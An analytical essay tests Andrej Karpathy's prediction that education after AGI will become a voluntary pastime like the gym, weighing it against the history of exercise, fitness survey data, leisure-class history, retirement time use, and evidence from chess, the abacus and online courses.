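# Karpathy's prediction that education after AGI will be like going to the gym

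## What did Karpathy predict, and why?

AI researcher and teacher Andrej Karpathy predicted that education will come to resemble exercise. He argued that once machines can do all the work that now earns people a living, nobody will need to study to get a job, but people will study anyway, for much the same reasons they go to the gym today. He spent only a few minutes on the comparison, near the end of a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, released on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 17 October 2025. His prediction assumes that people will keep training their minds when nothing practical depends on it, just as they kept training their bodies when machines took over the lifting. Evidence about human motives can support or weaken that claim.

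### Karpathy and Eureka Labs

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI in 2015, directed AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again in 2024, according to Daring Fireball's *Andrej Karpathy Joined Anthropic* (2026). He has taught for about as long as he has done research. He built CS231n, which he thinks was Stanford's first course on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), and later made a popular series of programming videos. Before CS231n, he ran a YouTube channel that taught a generation of competitors to solve the Rubik's Cube quickly, according to Roytburg's *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’* (2026).

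On 16 July 2024 he announced a company, Eureka Labs, that would combine the two careers. Under the plan, which Willison (2024) quoted that day in *Introducing Eureka Labs*, a human teacher designs the course and an AI teaching assistant guides each student through it. Karpathy reasoned that excellent teachers are scarce and cannot personally tutor eight billion people, but that generative AI makes similar tutoring feasible. VentureBeat reported that he wanted the company to help more people learn something, and to help each person learn more subjects than anyone can manage unaided. The first course was to be LLM101n, in which students with little background in computer science build a chatbot from scratch. At the launch it was only a placeholder on the code-sharing site GitHub.

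Fifteen months later he described Eureka to Patel as an attempt to build Starfleet Academy, the elite technical school in *Star Trek*. He imagined a physical institution with full-time students and a lower, digital tier open to everyone. He would hire faculty for subjects outside his own field, and AI would take over some of the teaching assistants' work and perhaps, much later, most of the course design. LLM101n was still unfinished. He had written its final project, nanochat, a small but complete language-model program, but had not yet built much of the material leading up to it or hired teaching assistants.

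### The argument from the gym

Karpathy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He said that OpenAI started with this definition, and that he has kept to it while others have loosened theirs. They usually leave out physical work. He called that a major concession because, by his rough guess, purely digital knowledge work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy.

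The strict definition matters because Karpathy was asking why anyone would go to school if "there's nothing to do for anyone", and a machine that could do only office work would still leave people physical work. He expects automation to spread gradually, first through digital work and later through physical work, with a transitional period in which people who understand the technology can still contribute. "Post-AGI" refers to the time after this transition, when production no longer needs human work. He did not say how people without wages would get an income.

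His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Motivation to study is easy to explain today, because people want to make money and education helps them do it.
2. AGI takes that motive away.
3. Physical strength has already been through the same change. Machines move heavy objects, so people do not need muscle for that purpose, and yet they go to the gym.
4. They go because exercise is fun and healthy and makes them attractive, an appeal that Karpathy considers deeply rooted in human evolution.
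5. Education will go the same way, so people will keep studying when it no longer pays.

He compressed this into a slogan, which he introduced as something he often says: "pre-AGI education is useful. Post-AGI education is fun."

Karpathy's slogan mentions only fun, but his argument also relies on health and good looks. Fun is an intrinsic reason to exercise, because it means exercising for its own sake. Health and good looks are instrumental reasons, like the salary people hope to get from a degree. Unlike a salary, though, they can't be supplied by a machine that does the work in someone's place. A driver who moves a load with a forklift gets no fitter. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether study also has benefits that people can get only by doing it themselves. Karpathy mentioned one, admiration, because he thinks people will look up to the learned, as they have for millennia.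 He did not say what the mental counterpart of health would be.

Karpathy's forecasts also go further than the gym comparison supports. The fact that people still go to the gym shows, at most, that some people will still study, but he said that anyone will speak five languages and know the basic undergraduate curriculum. At the extreme, he imagines knowledge as a sport, with an Olympics for people who do with their minds what powerlifters do with their bodies. Patel offered the parallel that hardly anyone a hundred years ago could have lifted what many gym-goers lift now, and Karpathy agreed at once. To conclude that anyone will learn this much, and not just some people, he needs a further claim about teaching.

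### The tutor

Karpathy accepts that few people learn much at present. He says this is because learning is hard and most people "bounce" off the material. They get stuck if it is too hard and bored if it is too easy. Both feel bad, and he compared the feeling to negative reward, the signal that discourages a behaviour in machine learning. When the level is right, he said, learning feels good. He therefore treats the reluctance to study as mostly a technical problem of building what he calls ramps to knowledge, where each step depends only on the steps before it. Patel applied this to online courses, suggesting that they have not taught everybody everything because it is so easy to get stuck in them that finishing one takes unusual motivation.

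Karpathy supports the claim with his own experience of learning Korean. He studied alone on the internet, then in a class of about ten people in Korea, and then with a private tutor. After a very short conversation, the tutor understood what he did and didn't know. She asked questions that showed how he thought about the language, then gave him tasks at the edge of his ability, so that he was always challenged and never lost. He felt that he was "the only constraint to learning", because nothing was badly explained or hard to find, and only how much he could memorise limited him. Here, an AI tutor means software that can do what this tutor did.

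He was clear that in October 2025 no large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came close to her skill at working out what a student understands. Learning from her had almost made him feel that there was no way he could build an AI tutor like that. He considered ChatGPT a valuable educational product already, but said that asking it to teach someone AI from the beginning would produce "slop". He compared this to his time as a computer vision consultant, when his most useful advice was often not to use AI. So Eureka was building a fairly conventional course while he waited for the technology to improve.

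The Korean lessons are thin evidence. They involved one adult who had chosen the subject, had already tried two other ways of learning it, and by his own account liked school so much that he stayed until he had a doctorate. They make it plausible that a good tutor helps a willing student go faster and further, but the forecast about "anyone" depends on whether a good tutor can make unwilling people willing. Patel isn't typical either. He told Karpathy that he was the ideal customer because his job requires him to learn a new subject every week, which is an instrumental reason. Karpathy himself said he loves learning for its own sake but also because it makes him useful and productive, and AGI would remove at least part of that second motive.

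Karpathy said he was betting on "the timelessness of human nature", and pointed to aristocrats and the ancient Greeks as people who had flourished when they did not have to work. If the bet fails, he expects something like *WALL-E*, the animated film in which machines look after an idle and helpless humanity, or *Idiocracy*, a comedy about a society that has become stupid. He would consider either outcome terrible, however impressive the technology. That fear led him to work on education. He thought he could make no unique difference at a leading AI lab, but that a school might help keep people from being sidelined. Still, he conceded to Patel that using education to keep humans in control of AI is a losing game in the long run. Because the prediction partly states what he wants to bring about, it deserves somewhat less weight as a forecast.

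### Effort in 2024, fun in 2025

Twenty months before the podcast, Karpathy had used the gym to make what looks like the opposite point. In a post on the "shortification" of learning, published on 10 February 2024, he complained about online videos that look educational but are really entertainment. "Learning is not supposed to be fun," he wrote; the main feeling should be effort. He compared the videos to a ten-minute workout from an online personality, and real study to a serious session at the gym. He also advised people to decide in advance whether they wanted to be entertained or to learn, because trying to do something in between achieves nothing. *A.Karpathy Has Spoken* (simdangelo, 2024) preserves the post's date and opening, and *The Mental Equivalent of Sweating* (eBiz Facts, 2024) quotes the passage about effort at greater length.

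The two statements only partly conflict. In 2025 he used "fun" to explain why people turn up, while in 2024 he was describing how the work should feel once they start. Someone can look forward to the gym and still find the last few repetitions unpleasant. Calling effort the primary feeling also leaves room for other feelings.

Two of Karpathy's remarks to Patel seem to conflict. He said that a good tutor would make learning anything trivial, and that "people will do it for fun because it's trivial", but a few minutes earlier he had said that a student must never face material that is too trivial. The remarks are compatible if the tutor makes everything *around* the learning trivial, such as finding the right text or getting a clear explanation, and leaves the learning itself demanding. His account of the Korean lessons supports this reading, since his own memory was still a limit at the end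 of them. On this reading, an AI tutor sets the difficulty, as a personal trainer picks the weight, and the student still does the work.

That reading makes his views consistent but weakens the forecast. If learning still takes effort, a tutor can remove the frustration and boredom, but we can no longer conclude that people will study because it is easy. Those who avoid studying because they dislike the effort will still have a reason to avoid it. The 2024 post suggests that there are many such people, since the viewers he described could have studied properly but preferred videos that only felt like studying. Better tutors will not make those videos go away. The 2024 picture of learning seems the more realistic of the two, and it also fits the gym comparison better, because exercise takes effort that many people choose not to make.

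It is unclear when Karpathy first linked the gym to life after AGI. He talked about education at length on the technology podcast No Priors in September 2024. The show notes for the episode, *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy*, list Eureka Labs, the effect of AI-driven education on status, and what young people should study. They do not mention the gym, but they are too brief to rule out that he discussed it.

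### Since the interview

Karpathy's view of what AI can teach changed quickly. On 20 March 2026 he appeared on No Priors again, in *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, and discussed microGPT, a 200-line program that reduces language model training to its essentials. A year earlier he would have made a video to explain it. This time he had tried to make a guide and concluded that it added little, because anyone could ask an AI agent to explain the code. *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education* (Paradžik, 2026) transcribes the exchange. Karpathy now saw his task as explaining things to agents, for example by writing down the order in which to introduce the ideas, and letting the agents adapt the explanation to each learner. He still thought he could explain things slightly better than the agents could, but did not expect that to last. The agents had failed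 to write microGPT itself, and he regarded that kind of simplification as his remaining contribution.

This partly matches the tutor he had described five months before. He now said agents had endless patience and could fit an explanation to a person's level. His Korean teacher did that too, but she also found out, without his asking, what he had failed to understand. In the microGPT example, the learner still has to ask the questions, and so has to want to know the answers. The claim about tutors can at least be tested before AGI arrives. If bad pacing is what keeps most people from learning, voluntary study should grow as AI tutors improve, including in subjects unrelated to anyone's job.

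In the same interview he said he felt freer to speak his mind outside the big labs, but worried that his judgment would drift if he could not see what they were developing. He thought that moving back and forth might be ideal. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reported that he would work on pre-training, the large training runs that give a model its basic knowledge, and help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. In his announcement he called the next few years at the frontier "especially formative". He said he remained deeply passionate about education and planned to resume his work on it "in time", which implies the work has stopped for now. He gave no date, and mentioned neither Eureka Labs nor LLM101n.

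## How did exercise become a pastime after machines took over heavy work?

Exercise became a pastime more slowly and less spontaneously than in Karpathy's argument, where machines took over the lifting and people went on training their bodies anyway. The ancient Greeks had gymnasiums, but modern organised exercise began around 1800, when most Europeans still did physical work, and its first promoters wanted to produce soldiers. Exercise became a mass leisure habit in the United States only in the 1970s. By then, governments, doctors, employers and advertisers had all promoted it. Today, only about a quarter of American adults say they exercise as much as official advice recommends.

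### From drill to leisure

Friedrich Ludwig Jahn, a Prussian schoolteacher, opened an outdoor gymnastics ground in Berlin in 1811, five years after Napoleon crushed the Prussian army. He wanted young men fit to fight for a German nation. The authorities, alarmed by his politics, arrested him and in 1820 banned public gymnastics. In Stockholm, Pehr Henrik Ling founded a state gymnastics institute in 1813, four years after Sweden lost Finland to Russia. It trained instructors for the army and schools, and Ling also prescribed movements as medical treatment. Most people in both countries still lived by farming, so neither man was trying to make up for work that machines had taken away.

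The machines built by the Swedish physician Gustav Zander are a closer parallel to Karpathy's prediction. Each exercised one group of muscles at a time, and some ran on steam. Zander opened an institute for them in Stockholm in 1865 and recommended them to people who sat in offices all day. Similar institutes followed in other European and American cities. Their clients were mostly well off and came for their health.

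The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) reached further down the social scale. It began in London in 1844 as a prayer and Bible group for shop workers, and from 1869 its American branches built gymnasiums, partly to give young men in the cities somewhere respectable to spend the evening. Many found the drill dull. In 1891 James Naismith, an instructor at the YMCA's training school in Massachusetts, invented basketball to make exercise more fun for a class tired of indoor gymnastics.

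Eugen Sandow, a Prussian-born strongman, promoted exercise as a way to look good. He posed on stage in the 1890s, opened an exercise institute in London in 1897, published a magazine, sold equipment by post and in 1901 staged a physique contest at the Royal Albert Hall. So by about 1900 some people were exercising for each of Karpathy's three motives (fun, health and attractiveness), but most of the population was not.

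### Was nobody strong a century ago?

Patel told Karpathy that he did not think anybody 100 years ago would have been "ripped" or able to "spontaneously bench two plates or three plates". Two plates means two 45-pound discs on each end of the barbell, which is 225 pounds (102 kg) including the bar, and three plates means 315 pounds (143 kg).

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In the late 1890s the wrestler George Hackenschmidt pressed about 360 pounds while lying on the floor. In 1905 Arthur Saxon raised about 370 pounds overhead with one hand, in a lift called the bent press. Lifting historians generally accept both feats, although strongmen's promoters often exaggerated. Photographs of Sandow from the 1890s show a ripped body that would stand out in a gym today. In 1922 Charles Atlas won a New York contest for the most perfectly developed man in America, and he later sold a training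 course by post.

Patel's point partly holds because he said "spontaneously". He was crediting systematic training, and few untrained people can lift such weights today either. Systematic training already existed in 1925, but far fewer people seem to have done it. In 2024, 32.9 percent of US adults did muscle-strengthening exercise at least twice a week, according to ODPHP, the disease-prevention office of the US health department. No comparable count exists for the 1920s, so the size of the increase is unknown. Patel's other example, the marathon, is easier to check. Fifteen men started the first Boston Marathon in 1897, and the race now takes about 30,000 runners. If study followed the same pattern, many more people would reach a level that a few reach already. Karpathy hopes for more than that, since his idea is that today's geniuses have barely begun to use the human mind.

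### The decline of physical work and the fitness booms

In *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, Church, Thomas and colleagues (2011) estimated how much the physical effort of American jobs has declined. They assigned each sector of the economy a typical effort level and counted its jobs each year. They rated farming, mining, construction and manufacturing as moderate effort, and every service sector as light or sedentary. The share of jobs requiring at least moderate effort fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 2008. Over the same period, the calories used in an average working day fell by about 140 for men and 124 for women. These declines are probably underestimates, because the method gives a factory job the same effort level in 2008 as in 1960, although machines had made much factory work lighter. The estimates also leave out the decades before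 1960, when tractors and electric motors were already replacing muscle.

The fitness booms came during this period, but the campaign for exercise began a little earlier. In the early 1950s, more than half of a sample of American children failed a simple test of strength and flexibility, compared with fewer than a tenth of European children. President Eisenhower responded in 1956 by setting up a council on youth fitness. The worry was again partly military, because of the Cold War. Commercial gyms were also spreading. Gyms had been rough places for boxers and weightlifters, but Vic Tanny added carpets and mirrors to his and sold long memberships on credit to women as well as men. His chain collapsed in the early 1960s.

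Running then became popular, with medical backing. Bill Bowerman, an athletics coach, and the cardiologist Waldo Harris published *Jogging* in 1967. A year later Kenneth Cooper, an Air Force doctor, published *Aerobics*, in which readers earned points for each activity and aimed for a weekly total. The New York City Marathon had 127 starters in 1970 and about 14,000 in 1980. Aerobic dance classes drew many women to exercise, and Jane Fonda released her first workout video in 1982. American gym memberships rose from 17.4 million in 1987 to 32.8 million in 2000.

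The timing fits Karpathy's account, since people took up exercise as their jobs became less physical. But about a century separates Zander's machines for office workers from Cooper's book, and the habit had help spreading. Doctors and officials warned of heart disease. American employers, who pay for much of their workers' health insurance, opened company gyms or paid towards memberships. In one study of three New England health clubs around 2000, half the members had joined through an employer. Clubs, magazines and shoe companies advertised heavily. A world without jobs would have no employers to subsidise study, although governments and sellers of courses could still promote it. And if study took as long to catch on as exercise did, the first generations after AGI would live before it became common.

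It is also doubtful that leisure exercise has made up for the lost work. Church and colleagues calculated that 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, the official minimum, would have offset the fall in effort at work. Yet the share of Americans who reach that minimum is often described as flat over recent decades. In surveys, about one in four said they reached it, but only one in 20 did when researchers measured people's movement with accelerometers.

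Some places have done better. In the Norwegian city of Tromsø, the share of jobs that were sedentary rose from 35 percent in 1979–80 to 57 percent in 2015–16, according to *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study*. The share of people exercising almost every day also rose, from 19 percent in 2007–08 to 28 percent in 2015–16.

Worldwide, though, a growing share of adults get too little physical activity. Strain, Flaxman and colleagues (2024) combined 507 surveys with 5.7 million participants in *National, regional, and global trends in insufficient physical activity among adults*, a project led with the World Health Organization. They counted all activity, including work, housework and travel. They estimate that 31.3 percent of adults did too little in 2022, up from 23.4 percent in 2000. The rate was 17.0 percent in low-income countries and 32.7 percent in high-income ones, and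 ranged from under 3 percent in Malawi to 66 percent in the United Arab Emirates. In South Asia, it rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in 2022.

Rich Western countries were an exception. Their rate fell from 31.6 to 27.7 percent, which is consistent with leisure exercise slowly filling the gap, although the margins of error overlap. On the whole, people who no longer have to move tend to move less, and only some choose to exercise instead, as in Karpathy's gym example.

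### Who exercises now

According to the Health & Fitness Association's *81 Million Americans Were Members of a Fitness Facility in 2025* (2026), a record 26.1 percent of Americans aged six and over belonged to a gym in 2025. The association, which represents the industry, counted nearly 7 billion visits. It found that 49.4 percent of members met the official advice on aerobic exercise (the kind that works the heart and lungs), against 24.5 percent of people who did not use a gym. Its head of research took this as a sign that gyms help people keep up the habit, which may be true, but people who already like exercise are also more likely to join.

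Government surveys give a different picture of everyone else. *Aerobic Physical Activity Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (Elgaddal and Kramarow, 2026) reported that 47.2 percent of all adults met the aerobic guideline in 2024, almost the same as the association's figure for gym members alone. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and a gap this large suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

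The full official advice adds muscle-strengthening exercise on two days a week. ODPHP's *Increase the proportion of adults who do enough aerobic and muscle-strengthening activity* reports that 26.4 percent of adults met both the aerobic and muscle-strengthening recommendations in 2024, up from 25.2 percent in 2020. The rate is 32.1 percent for adults under 45 but 15.5 percent for those 65 and over. Most people over 65 have stopped working, so free time alone does not lead people to exercise, though poor health explains some of the difference.

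Exercise also takes up little of the day. On an average day in 2025, 23.4 percent of Americans aged 15 and over took part in sport, exercise or recreation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. The average for the whole age group, including people who did none, was about 20 minutes a day, compared with more than two and a half hours for television.

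People with more money and more schooling exercise more in their free time. Elgaddal and Kramarow found that 35.4 percent of adults below the poverty line met the aerobic guideline, compared with 56.5 percent of those with incomes at least four times the poverty line. The share rose from 32.3 percent of adults who had not finished high school to 58.5 percent of college graduates. The education gap is proportionally wider for the full advice, though not in percentage points. Haile and Zablotsky reported that 12.2 percent of adults with a high school education or less met both parts in 2022, compared with 33.6 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or higher.

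The evidence most relevant to Karpathy's argument compares people whose work is still physical with people whose work is not. *Association Between Leisure-Time Physical Activity and Occupation Activity Level* (Nakayama, Van Dyke and colleagues, 2024) used a 2020 survey of 14,814 working adults. In their free time, 26.1 percent of people in the most active jobs met both parts of the exercise advice, compared with 30.6 percent in the least active jobs and 32.4 percent in those in between. If the work caused all of these differences, taking the physical effort out of a job would lead only about five more people in a hundred to exercise regularly.

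Even that may be too many, since people in physical jobs have less schooling on average, and people with less schooling exercise less whatever their job. When Nakayama and colleagues adjusted for education, age, sex and ethnicity, a smaller gap remained among people working 40 hours a week or more, but they found no clear difference among those working fewer hours. One plausible explanation is that long days of physical work leave people too tired to exercise, or with too little time.

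The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Associations between physical activity levels and socioeconomic and occupational factors* (2026) describes earlier research in which poorer groups were more active at work and in travel, while richer groups were more active in their leisure time. *Social inequalities in leisure-time and transport-related physical activity* (2026) reports that leisure exercise rose in Brazil over ten years but inequality in it widened, and that white men with more education stayed the most active.

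How much this gap matters for the prediction depends on its cause. If poorer people exercise less because they lack money, time or somewhere safe to run, a rich society without jobs could remove most of the gap. If they exercise less because they are less likely to pick up a taste for self-improvement at home and at school, the gap would probably survive, and voluntary study would appeal mainly to people who already do well at studying. None of these surveys can separate the two explanations, but the Brazilian result is a reason not to assume that the gap will close by itself.

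### Paying for the gym and staying away

Many people who want to exercise, and pay to do it, still don't go to the gym much. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses records from 1997 to 2001 for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Staff swiped a card at each visit, so the data did not rely on anyone's memory.

Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600. Members who stopped going kept their contracts for more than two full months, on average, after their last visit.

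DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation for their findings is that gym members overestimate their future self-control, or how efficiently they will fit the visits in. The gym users who gave forecasts expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. Someone who knows they are lazy might reasonably pay a flat fee in advance so that each visit feels free, but people who understood their own laziness would not have overestimated their visits by so much. Pressure from sales staff could explain many of the other findings, but not this overestimate.

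The same model fits studying equally well, since the effort comes at once and the benefit comes later. So what people say they would learn if they had the time is poor evidence of what they will learn. If would-be students overestimated themselves as much as these gym users did, they would do less than half the studying they planned.

Gym members may go more often now than they did then. The Health & Fitness Association says the share of members who never go has fallen from around 10 percent to 4.6 percent. Its total of 7 billion visits works out to at most 86 a year per member, or about seven a month, compared with the 4.3 that DellaVigna and Malmendier recorded. But the newer figure comes from a survey and the older one from card-reader records, so part of the increase could be due to members overestimating their visits.

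### If study followed exercise exactly

If machines did all mental work and people studied as often as Americans now exercise, the number who studied regularly would depend on what counts as regular. The table applies today's exercise rates to 1,000 people.

| "Studies regularly" is the mental equivalent of | People out of 1,000 | Exercise figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the aerobic guideline | 472 | Elgaddal and Kramarow |
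| Meeting both parts of the advice | 264 | ODPHP |
| Belonging to a gym | 261, of whom 12 never go | Health & Fitness Association |
| Exercising on a given day | 234 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Meeting the aerobic guideline, by accelerometer | 50 | Church and colleagues |

The measure in the second row best matches what Karpathy has in mind, because it requires both steady practice and some harder work each week. If people studied at that rate, 264 in 1,000 would do so regularly, or about 70 million of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. If the gap by education also carried over, the rate would be 122 in 1,000 among people with a high school education or less and 336 in 1,000 among graduates.

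At the exerciser's minimum of 150 minutes a week, these students would study for 130 hours a year. On days when they attend class, Americans spend 4.8 hours there, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a year of study would equal about 27 days of classes. An undergraduate curriculum would take decades at that pace, though enthusiasts would do far more than the minimum, as they do in the gym.

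The exercise rates come from a population in which most people still have jobs. People without work would have more time to exercise, which could raise the rates, but they would also have more time for television. If people studied at the rates they now exercise, the result would fall far short of Karpathy's forecast that anyone will speak five languages, but it would still be a great change from the present. On an average day in 2025, 40 in 1,000 Americans attended a class for a degree, certificate or licence. Only about three in 1,000 attended one for any other reason, although 161 in 1,000 read for their own interest.

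## Do people study when they have no need to?

Some people do, but they are usually a minority. The leisured classes of the past produced much of the world's scholarship, although most of their members learned little. Today, people with more free time read somewhat more than others and watch far more television, but they take almost no courses. When machines take over a skill, whether the skill survives seems to depend on why people learned it.

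### The leisured Greeks

Karpathy's evidence is the aristocrats and ancient Greeks, who he told Patel lived in "little pocket environments that were post-AGI in a certain sense". The Greeks give him some support. The word "school" comes from *scholē*, the Greek word for leisure, and Athenians exercised and studied in the same places. Gymnasiums were public training grounds, and teachers went there because young men with free time did. Plato taught at a gymnasium called the Academy, and Aristotle taught at one called the Lyceum.

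Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that if a shuttle could weave and a lyre could play by itself, masters would have no need of slaves. In his ideal city, citizens could not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because virtue and politics required leisure, and he thought it best for slaves to farm the land. Machines would remove the injustice of slavery, but the example still describes a small class, since even in Athens most citizens farmed or practised a trade.

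In the last book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asked what people should do with leisure, which he considered the purpose of work. He rejected amusement, which he compared to a medicine for people tired by their work. He argued that some subjects are worth studying purely for the intellectual enjoyment they give in leisure, and his main example was music. He contrasted music with gymnastics, which he considered useful for health and strength. Karpathy reverses this by using exercise as his model of something people do without needing to.

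Aristotle also considered why anyone should learn music when professionals play it better, a question that a student after AGI could ask about any subject. He gave the examples of the kings of Persia, who had others play for them, and the Spartans, who said they could judge a melody without having learned to play. He answered that people who have never performed are rarely good judges of a performance. So children should learn to play, but stop well short of the standard of professional contests, and they may give up playing when they are older. His argument is a reason to learn what a machine does better, but it calls for much less learning than Karpathy hopes for.

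Aristotle described something close to Karpathy's forecast. He wrote that wealth gave the Greeks more leisure around the time of the Persian Wars, and they pursued every kind of knowledge, with "more zeal than discernment". The flute became so popular in Athens that most free men could play it. He was writing more than a century later, so this is weak evidence. Sparta is a counterexample, because its citizens had serfs to farm for them but spent their free time training for war. Aristotle blamed their lawgiver for never teaching them how to live in peace.

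He therefore wanted the state to educate children for leisure. He did not expect them to enjoy all of it, since learning "is accompanied with pain" and the young avoid anything that isn't made pleasant. This is closer to Karpathy's 2024 post about effort than to his 2025 slogan about fun. Under this plan, adults who studied by choice would first have been made to study as children.

### Keynes and Russell on the rich

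In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might need to work only 15 hours a week. The rich of his time already had that freedom, and he found their example depressing. He thought most of those with a private income and no duties or ties had failed disastrously to find a good use for their time. He still hoped that other people would do better once they had more practice.

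The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a four-hour working day in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). He credited the leisure class with nearly everything we call civilisation, including the arts and sciences, but thought that having such a class was a very wasteful way to get them. The class might produce one Darwin, he wrote, but also tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything more intelligent than fox-hunting and punishing poachers.

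Keynes and Russell can both be right, because Keynes was describing the typical rich person and Russell was describing what the whole class achieved. Karpathy predicts what "anyone" will know, so the typical person matters more for his forecast, and Russell's fox-hunters support Keynes's view of that person. Many aristocrats also had practical reasons to study, since they had estates to manage, and rhetoric and languages helped them in politics and diplomacy. If AGI took over that work too, people would be more like the rich without duties whom Keynes described.

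Russell was less pessimistic. He thought city people preferred passive pleasures, such as the cinema and the radio, because work used up their energy, and that they would become more active if they worked less. We can check this against people who have stopped working.

### Retirement and guaranteed income

Keynes was wrong to predict a 15-hour work week, as the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) said in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. Much of the extra leisure came in retirement instead, as people spent longer retired and stayed healthier. Older people are therefore the largest group living roughly as Keynes expected.

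Americans of retirement age hardly study at all in the formal sense. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), those aged 65 to 74 spent an average of 0.03 hours a day, or about two minutes, on educational activities in 2025, and those aged 75 and over spent approximately zero. The two groups had 6.9 and 7.4 hours of leisure a day, respectively. The table compares people over 65 with those about to reach that age, using figures from the Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026).

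| Average hours a day, 2025 | Ages 55–64 | Ages 65 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leisure and sport | 5.21 | 7.11 | +1.90 |
| Watching television | 3.06 | 4.30 | +1.24 |
| Reading for personal interest | 0.21 | 0.53 | +0.32 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 0.37 | 0.56 | +0.19 |
| Sport, exercise and recreation | 0.25 | 0.31 | +0.06 |

Television accounts for about two-thirds of the extra leisure, and reading for about a sixth. This counts against Russell, since most of these people no longer have a job to tire them out, although poor health may limit what some of them can do. The reading figures are more encouraging for Karpathy, since people over 65 read for about 32 minutes a day, more than twice as long as any younger group. Some of that reading is surely serious study, which the survey would not count as education. But the figures compare different generations at one point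 in time, so the older group may simply have grown up reading more.

Some retired people organise their own study. Britain's u3a movement, originally the University of the Third Age, runs groups in which members teach one another without exams or qualifications. It has about 400,000 members, equivalent to roughly 3% of people over 65.

Younger people rarely get this kind of freedom, but a large American trial gave some of them a little of it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. Participants used a phone app to record how they spent one weekday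 and one weekend day each month.

Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the others, and their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The researchers could rule out even small changes in time spent on self-improvement or exercise, and they found no significant effect on degrees. Participants in their twenties may have gained somewhat more education, but that result was not statistically significant, and older participants gained slightly less if anything. *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the study, also suggests that younger adults may have used the money to enrol in college and work less while there.

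The trial is weak evidence about life after AGI. It freed an average of 12 minutes a day, which is not enough for a course, and more than half the participants had children at home. They also knew the money would stop after three years. On the other hand, education could still have raised their future pay, so they had a reason to study that people after AGI would lack.

### Chess and the abacus

Another test of the prediction is whether people still practise mental skills that machines do better. Chess is the obvious example in Karpathy's favour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human, but people have kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, opened in 2007 and passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, but the game has clearly grown. Much of the growth came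 in 2020, because people were stuck at home and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy.

Study of the abacus, by contrast, has declined. Skill with the *soroban*, the Japanese abacus, used to help people get jobs in banks and offices, and Japan's chambers of commerce ran graded examinations in it. Entries peaked at roughly two million a year around 1980, as cheap electronic calculators were spreading, and had fallen by about 90% by the mid-2000s. The number of children in Japan fell by only about a third in that time, so a shrinking population explains just a small part of the drop. Most learners today are children whose parents hope the abacus will improve their concentration and mental arithmetic.

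Chess has some advantages as a pastime. Every game is different, and spectators can follow the struggle between two people. Ratings also let a website match players of equal strength within seconds, which keeps the game at the right difficulty, much as Karpathy wants a tutor to do. But the abacus also has grades and national championships, so competition and rankings can't be enough to keep a skill popular.

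The more important difference is probably that hardly anyone learned chess to get a job, so ordinary players still had their reasons to play after computers surpassed them. Calculators, by contrast, took away the main reason to learn the abacus. Karpathy says most people now study to make money, which makes education as a whole more like the abacus. Some subjects might survive as chess did, especially those that people already enjoy and can compete in. But even a game can lose its appeal for someone who wanted to be the best. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that AI could not be defeated.

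Admiration for the learned might also keep people studying, as Karpathy expects, but Cowen thinks being knowledgeable will bring less status when AI knows more. He expects looks, charisma and presence in person to matter more. He now writes fewer books and says he makes about two and a half times as many appearances in person as before GPT-4 came out in 2023. He still expects audiences to care about philosophy and music because a human made them, much as they care about chess played by humans. Cowen's view is a reason not to assume the admiration will last, though neither man offers data.

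### Free courses and AI tutors

Karpathy would say that the people in these examples lacked a good tutor to set the right pace. Records of online courses only partly support him. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente studied the free courses that Harvard and MIT had put online since 2012. About half of the people who registered never opened the course, so its pacing can't have put them off.

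Only about 3 percent of all participants in 2017–18 finished, compared with 46 percent of those who had paid for a certificate. Both groups had the same lessons, so the gap must come from differences between the people. Those who paid were probably more determined and may have been better prepared. Still, more than half of them did not finish, and a tutor might have helped some of those.

Software that adjusts the difficulty has also existed for years. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt reviewed the evidence for popular school maths programs, several of which choose exercises to suit each child. The studies that found benefits typically counted only the roughly 5 percent of children who used the programs for the recommended time. These programs are much cruder than Karpathy's Korean teacher, and children's use of them depends partly on the school. But they show that setting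 the right difficulty is not enough to make most children practise.

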